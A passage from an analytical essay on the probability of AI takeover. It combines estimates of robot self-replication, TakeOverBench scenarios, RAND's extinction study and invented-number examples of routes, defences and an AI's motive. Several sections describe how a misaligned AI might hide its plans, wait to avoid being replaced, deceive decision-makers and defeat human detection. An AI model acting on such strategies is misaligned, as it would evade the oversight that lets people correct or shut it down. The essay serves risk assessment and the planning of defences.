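Here a is the number of robots in billions, and K describes how much a larger population raises or lowers each robot's productivity. If K is zero, robots simply have to build replacements faster than they wear out. Suppose each robot makes one new robot a year, counting its share of the mining, chip-making and repairs:

| Average working life | What happens to the population |
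|---|---|
| 5 years | Doubles in about 10 months |
| 2 years | Doubles in about 17 months |
| 1 year | Stays the same |
| 6 months | Halves in about 8 months |

So durability, which concerns Lee, could determine whether a robot economy grows or dies out. Nobody has the data to estimate r, and Zaccone and colleagues present their work as a way to find the threshold, not as a forecast.

Binder estimated how fast an automated economy could grow from US government records of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculates that if AI could do all human work, an economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Today's economy cannot grow this fast because extra factories would have no workers. An automated economy could build the workers too, and put most of its output into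 further growth.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, considers how quickly robots could earn enough to pay for more robots, and concludes that the robot population might double in a matter of months. It also points out that fruit flies and duckweed copy themselves much faster than any factory, and that duckweed can double its mass in less than two days. As with nanotechnology, these living examples show that fast copying is possible, but they don't show that it is easy.

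These estimates depend heavily on how well the robots work. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot which works around the clock and replaces labour costing $30 an hour would recover its price in six weeks. A robot that worked only 1,250 hours a year, at two-fifths of a person's speed, would take two years to pay for itself.

The estimates also describe an economy that is already automated. Binder expects today's economy to take several years to double the first time, because it has few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make more. Electricity generation alone would take about four years to double.

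Denain and Rivière studied this early period, assuming that demand for robots soars at the end of 2027, that people manage the work, and that robots don't build robots. They think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5 to 10 million is plausible. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually more than two years in the West. The scarcest parts are precision gears for the joints. The world's current output would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year.

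Ten million new robots a year would change many industries, but they would not replace the tens of millions of people on whom AI depends, at least not for some years. Self-sustaining infrastructure is therefore not easy for an AI to build. (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders likewise treated cheap, capable robots as a separate hurdle.)

### Letting people build it

An AI could avoid most of these difficulties by waiting for people to automate the economy. Companies would then pay for the factories and failed experiments, thousands of engineers could help without knowing that the AI had its own plans, and the AI would not need to hide the robots.

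People have strong reasons to build robots and automate work. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expected enormous pressure to build a robot economy, because whoever built one first would gain huge economic and military advantages. Superintelligent AIs might begin by coaching unskilled workers through construction jobs over the phone. Binder doubts that bans on robots would last long, since countries that allowed them would become much richer than those that didn't. Cotra expects AI companies and chip-makers to automate their own work within a couple of years of AIs becoming capable of it.

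Waiting therefore makes it much more likely that the AI can do without people, but it also gives people time to discover what the AI wants, improve alignment, or replace it with a newer model with different goals. Suppose people have a 10% chance each year of discovering and replacing a misaligned AI. It then has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. If there is a 70% chance that the economy can run without people by then, waiting has about a 24% chance of success. Waiting 20 years has only a 12% chance, even if full automation is certain by then, because people will probably have discovered and replaced the AI.

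People could also keep some essential jobs for themselves. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That would hardly slow the boom, yet the AIs would still depend on people. It is unclear whether anybody would insist on this, because each company could save money by automating its own share of those jobs.

The extra time matters most early on. Once AIs run the farms, power stations and armies, switching them off could itself cause a disaster, and officials may hesitate even with good evidence. If their hesitation cut the yearly chance of replacing an AI from 10% to 3%, one that waited ten years would succeed about 52% of the time instead of 24%.

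## How the premises combine

Even an AI that waits for people to automate the economy needs some way to take power from them, such as a virus or control of an army. Most takeover scenarios combine several such tools. A route to takeover works only if every tool in it works, but the AI needs only one route to work. Two people can therefore agree on how likely each tool is to work and still reach very different probabilities of takeover, if one assumes a single route that requires every tool and the other assumes that any one of five tools would be enough.

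### Four scenarios on one website

TakeOverBench, the website that tracks progress on the nine capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues, uses both connections. The Existential Risk Observatory launched it in January 2026 with PauseAI, which campaigns for a temporary halt to training the most powerful AIs. The two groups describe four takeover scenarios and list what each requires:

| Scenario | Capabilities required |
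|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Seven, including situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Six, including the same four |
| Collusion among AIs in powerful positions | Situational awareness, long-horizon planning and political strategy |
| Self-improvement | AI development |

Any one of the scenarios would produce a takeover, but each requires every premise in its row. Three of the four require both situational awareness and long-horizon planning, so an AI that lacked either could follow only the self-improvement scenario.

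Listing fewer capabilities doesn't make a takeover scenario more likely. If each capability had an independent 50% chance, the scenario that lists seven would have a 0.8% chance and the scenario that lists one would have a 50% chance. But the AI in TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* would still need autonomy, resources and influence before it could take over. The list leaves these out because the AI would gain them by improving itself.

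The site's makers claim only that such takeovers become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities, and they admit that nobody knows exactly how much of each capability is dangerous. One of their measures is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete half the time. They first set 100% at eight hours, then moved it to 40 after a reader pointed out that eight was too short to make a takeover plausible. A model at eight hours would drop from 100% to 20% with no change in its abilities. Until somebody settles such thresholds, people with the same test results can disagree about whether a premise is true.

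### RAND's three ways to kill everyone

Vermeer's team at RAND began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the requirements the team found for each.

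An AI might start a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people who make those decisions, or if it seized control of the weapons. Any of the three would be enough for a war, but the team thought people would survive the war itself. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American, even attacks on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. A fourth way to start the war would therefore not make extinction more likely.

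To cause extinction with pathogens, an AI would have to acquire, design, process, weaponise and release them, then find and kill the people who had isolated themselves. To heat the climate, it would have to organise the manufacture of a few hundred million tonnes of powerful greenhouse gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, while hiding their purpose and effects. The team considered the gases an extinction threat but could not see exactly how an AI would help cause it.

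All three methods also share the four requirements that Vermeer's team identified, so the whole argument has this form:

goal AND control of physical systems AND persuasion and concealment AND survival without people AND (nuclear war OR pathogens OR gases)

If each of the first four premises had a 50% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the overall probability could not exceed 6.25%, even if all three methods were certain to work or more methods were added.

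The methods might also work in combination. The RAND team noted that a pathogen might not have to kill more than 99% of people if the AI also fired nuclear weapons at the places where the survivors lived. Anyone who assesses each weapon only on its own will miss a route that needs both.

The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that nothing limits an AI to these three methods. This matters less than it seems to, because a new method would probably have the same four requirements. The Observatory's historical example is a better objection. In 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and this was enough to make the Netherlands surrender.

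An army had also already invaded the Netherlands, so the example shows that a country can surrender after few deaths, but not that it would surrender without much force. Still, an AI that won because people surrendered would not need to survive without them, which removes one of the four requirements.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose somebody has built a very capable AI, and a reader estimates the chance that each tool would be easy for it: 10% for nanotechnology, 50% for biological weapons, 70% for hacking, 40% for robotics and 40% for manipulation. For now, we assume the five are independent.

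If a takeover needs all five tools, its chance is:

0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0056, or about 0.6%

If any one tool is enough, the chance is:

1 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.95, or 95%

The second figure is 170 times the first, and both follow from the same five beliefs. Neither structure is realistic. The takeover stories fit three routes better:

- Nanotechnology alone, since in Yudkowsky's story it provides both the weapon and the industry.
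- Biological weapons and robotics, with a virus to remove people and robots to do their work.
- Hacking, manipulation and robotics, with the first two giving the AI control of networks and institutions and the robots making it independent of human labour.

Two of the routes need robots, so it is simplest to treat the cases with and without easy robotics separately. Without it (60%), both of those routes fail. With it (40%), they both fail only if biological weapons are not easy and hacking and manipulation are not both easy, which has a chance of 0.5 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.4), or 36%. The chance that both fail is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.36, or about 74%. Nanotechnology has a 90% chance of failing too:

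1 − 0.9 × 0.744 = 0.33, or 33%

The next table shows how that 33% would change if the reader became certain about one tool and left the other four alone.

| Tool | Total if it is certainly not easy | Total if it is certainly easy |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 26% | 100% |
| Biological weapons | 20% | 46% |
| Hacking | 28% | 35% |
| Robotics | 10% | 68% |
| Manipulation | 28% | 41% |

Hacking is the most probable of the five premises, but proof that it is easy would raise the total probability by only two percentage points, because the AI would still need manipulation and robots. Robotics matters much more because two routes depend on it. Lowering the probability of robotics from 40% to 10% would reduce the total from 33% to 16%.

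The choice of routes matters as much as the probabilities. If people kept working for the AI after surrendering, hacking and manipulation might be enough without robots. The total would then be 48%, even though the reader's estimate for each tool stayed the same.

### One cause behind several tools

The five premises are unlikely to be independent, because they all concern the same AI. A very strong AI would probably be better at everything. In the next version of the example, there is a 40% chance that the AI is strong and a 60% chance that it is weaker:

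| Tool | Strong AI | Weaker AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Biological weapons | 80% | 30% | 50% |
| Hacking | 100% | 50% | 70% |
| Robotics | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| Manipulation | 70% | 20% | 40% |

The averages are the same as before, but the results are different:

| Structure | Independent tools | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| All five needed | 0.6% | 3.9% |
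| Any one enough | 95% | 87% |
| Three routes | 33% | 34% |

The first result rises more than sixfold because the successes are now correlated. A strong AI has all five tools about 10% of the time, and a weaker one never does. The second result falls because the failures are correlated too. A weaker AI has a 22% chance of having no easy tool, compared with 5% when the tools were independent.

With three routes, the two effects almost cancel, though they would not cancel so closely with other numbers. Each route that combines tools becomes more likely to work. The chance rises from 20% to 26% for biological weapons and robotics, and from 11% to 21% for hacking, manipulation and robotics. But the routes now tend to work for the same AIs, and a second working route for the same AI adds nothing in this calculation.

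The 34% is an average over a strong AI, which has at least one working route 74% of the time, and a weaker one, which has one only 7% of the time. Some of the dispute over takeover may therefore come from people having different AIs in mind. Yudkowsky and Soares are writing about the strong one, while many sceptics picture something closer to the weaker one.

### Do abilities rise together?

Test results suggest that a common cause exists. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed July 2026 data from a public leaderboard, covering 96 configurations (models at particular settings) with scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.79, where 1 means two benchmarks ranked the models identically. A single dimension, roughly how good a model is in general, accounted for 79% of the variation in scores.

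Some of this pattern exists because newer models are better at most things. By a slightly different measure, the main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, this fell by about 15 percentage points, so most of the pattern remained.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also found one dominant factor, across 156 models and ten benchmarks. It points out that many of these benchmarks may measure the same thing. Its data came from the same organisation as Zhu's, so it does not separately confirm Zhu's finding.

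The pattern may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used four benchmarks and found that the main factor's share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when companies began to build models that reason at length before answering. These groups are far too small to establish a trend, and Krakauer calls the results provisional.

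None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can grow a virus or repair a motor. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Carter Musheno argues that dangerous abilities advance unevenly. In his account, people's ability to cause harm depends on the expertise, money and equipment they already have, plus whatever help AI adds, and AI helps more with some harms than with others. Hacking is a convenient skill to train because it happens entirely on computers and developers can easily check whether an attempt worked. Nuclear and biological weapons require enriched uranium or the materials for a pathogen, which advice alone cannot supply.

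In one of Musheno's examples, from August 2026, researchers had AI models design thousands of viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of them, and 16 worked. Experts still had to test the AI's designs in a laboratory to find out which ones worked.

Both findings can be true, because a stronger AI may have better chances with all five tools even if some tools become easy years before others. Dates combine the way probabilities do. A route opens when the last of its tools becomes easy, and a takeover becomes possible when the first route opens.

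Suppose, again with invented figures, that hacking becomes easy in year 1, manipulation in year 4, biological weapons in year 5, robotics in year 11 and nanotechnology in year 25. Both routes that need robots become possible in year 11. A five-year delay in robotics would postpone the danger by five years, while the same delay in hacking would have no effect. From year 5 to year 11, AIs could hack, manipulate people and design pathogens but would still need human labour. They could do terrible damage, though a failed takeover attempt might also give people the warning shot that some sceptics hope for.

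### Defences that cover several routes

A defence is most valuable if several routes depend on what it protects. In the worked example, air filters would obstruct only the route that uses biological weapons. Keeping robots and power supplies under reliable human control would obstruct two of the three routes, and detection could affect all three. If people had a 50% chance of discovering a plot in time, whichever route the AI chose, the total would fall from 33% to about 17%.

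These benefits shrink if the AI can find a substitute. Control over robots protects people much less if the AI can threaten or pay enough people to do the robots' work. The best defences therefore protect something the AI cannot replace.

Safeguards can also share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, with a disaster only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If all ten always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

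Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI with seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively concluded that many but not all of the techniques share the same weaknesses. Two of these conditions are developers refusing to accept the drawbacks of a safer system and a sudden or extreme increase in AI ability. The techniques are meant to stop an AI from having the goal of taking over, but a sudden increase in ability could also defeat network security, virus detection and human supervision at the same time.

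A new safeguard may therefore be worth having even if it is fairly unreliable. If an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding one that fails 5% of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5% risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 30% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a risk of 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%.

### When an easy takeover creates the motive

So far the example has covered only whether the AI could take over, but a takeover also requires that it want to. If there is a 30% chance that it does, independent of its abilities, the total probability becomes 0.34 × 0.3, or about 10%. Every route requires the motive, so the total could not exceed 30% even if the AI were certain to be able to take over.

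Carlsmith has argued, however, that motive depends partly on means. A rational AI would compare its best plan for taking over with the best thing it could do without taking over. Its choice would depend on how satisfied it was with that alternative, how much it wanted control, how strongly it objected to the things it would have to do on the way, how likely it was to succeed, and how bad failure would be. If it weighs these as an expected value, it attempts a takeover when:

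p × S + (1 − p) × F > A

Here p is the AI's chance of success, S is the value it puts on success (less anything it would dislike doing to get there), F is the value it puts on a failed attempt, and A is the value it puts on the peaceful alternative. Suppose S is 100, F is 0 and A is 90. The AI will then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%, so with the same goals it would leave people alone at 80% and attack at 95%.

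The number of routes to takeover matters too. Training might leave an AI unwilling to kill people or lie to them. If the only route involves killing, that unwillingness protects people, but an AI with many routes may find one it doesn't object to. If each route independently has a 40% chance of being acceptable to the AI, the chance that at least one of five routes is acceptable is 92%.

Carlsmith illustrates this with an example he attributes to Bostrom, in which an AI that has to make one paperclip takes over the world to keep checking that the paperclip exists. The plan makes sense only if a takeover has almost no downside for the AI. If the attempt had even a 1% chance of leading people to switch the AI off and destroy the paperclip, leaving the world alone would look much more attractive. Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk relies heavily on takeover being easy in many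 different ways. If a takeover might well fail, one has to know much more about the AI's goals to judge whether it would try.

Evidence about how difficult the tools are can therefore affect the total probability twice, because greater difficulty makes a takeover less likely to succeed and an AI less likely to attempt one.

One reader of Carlsmith's argument thought even very capable AIs would usually prefer lawful trade, because wars are expensive and other AIs might fight back. This would be a good reason to expect less violence, but not necessarily fewer takeovers, since AIs could gain lasting control lawfully.

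To finish the example, suppose that a strong AI has a 60% chance of wanting to take over and a weaker one has a 10% chance. The average is still 30%, but now the AIs with the motive are mostly the ones with the means:

0.4 × 0.74 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.07 × 0.1 = 0.18, or 18%

This is nearly double the 10% from treating motive and means as unrelated. Strong AIs could also be less likely to want a takeover, because they might be better aligned or might get so much of what they want peacefully that they have little reason to fight. If the chance of wanting a takeover were 15% for a strong AI and 40% for a weaker one, the average would again be 30%, but the joint probability would be only 6%.

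In each of these two cases, 30% of all the AIs want a takeover, but among the AIs that could take over, the share that would want to is about 54% in the first case and about 18% in the second.
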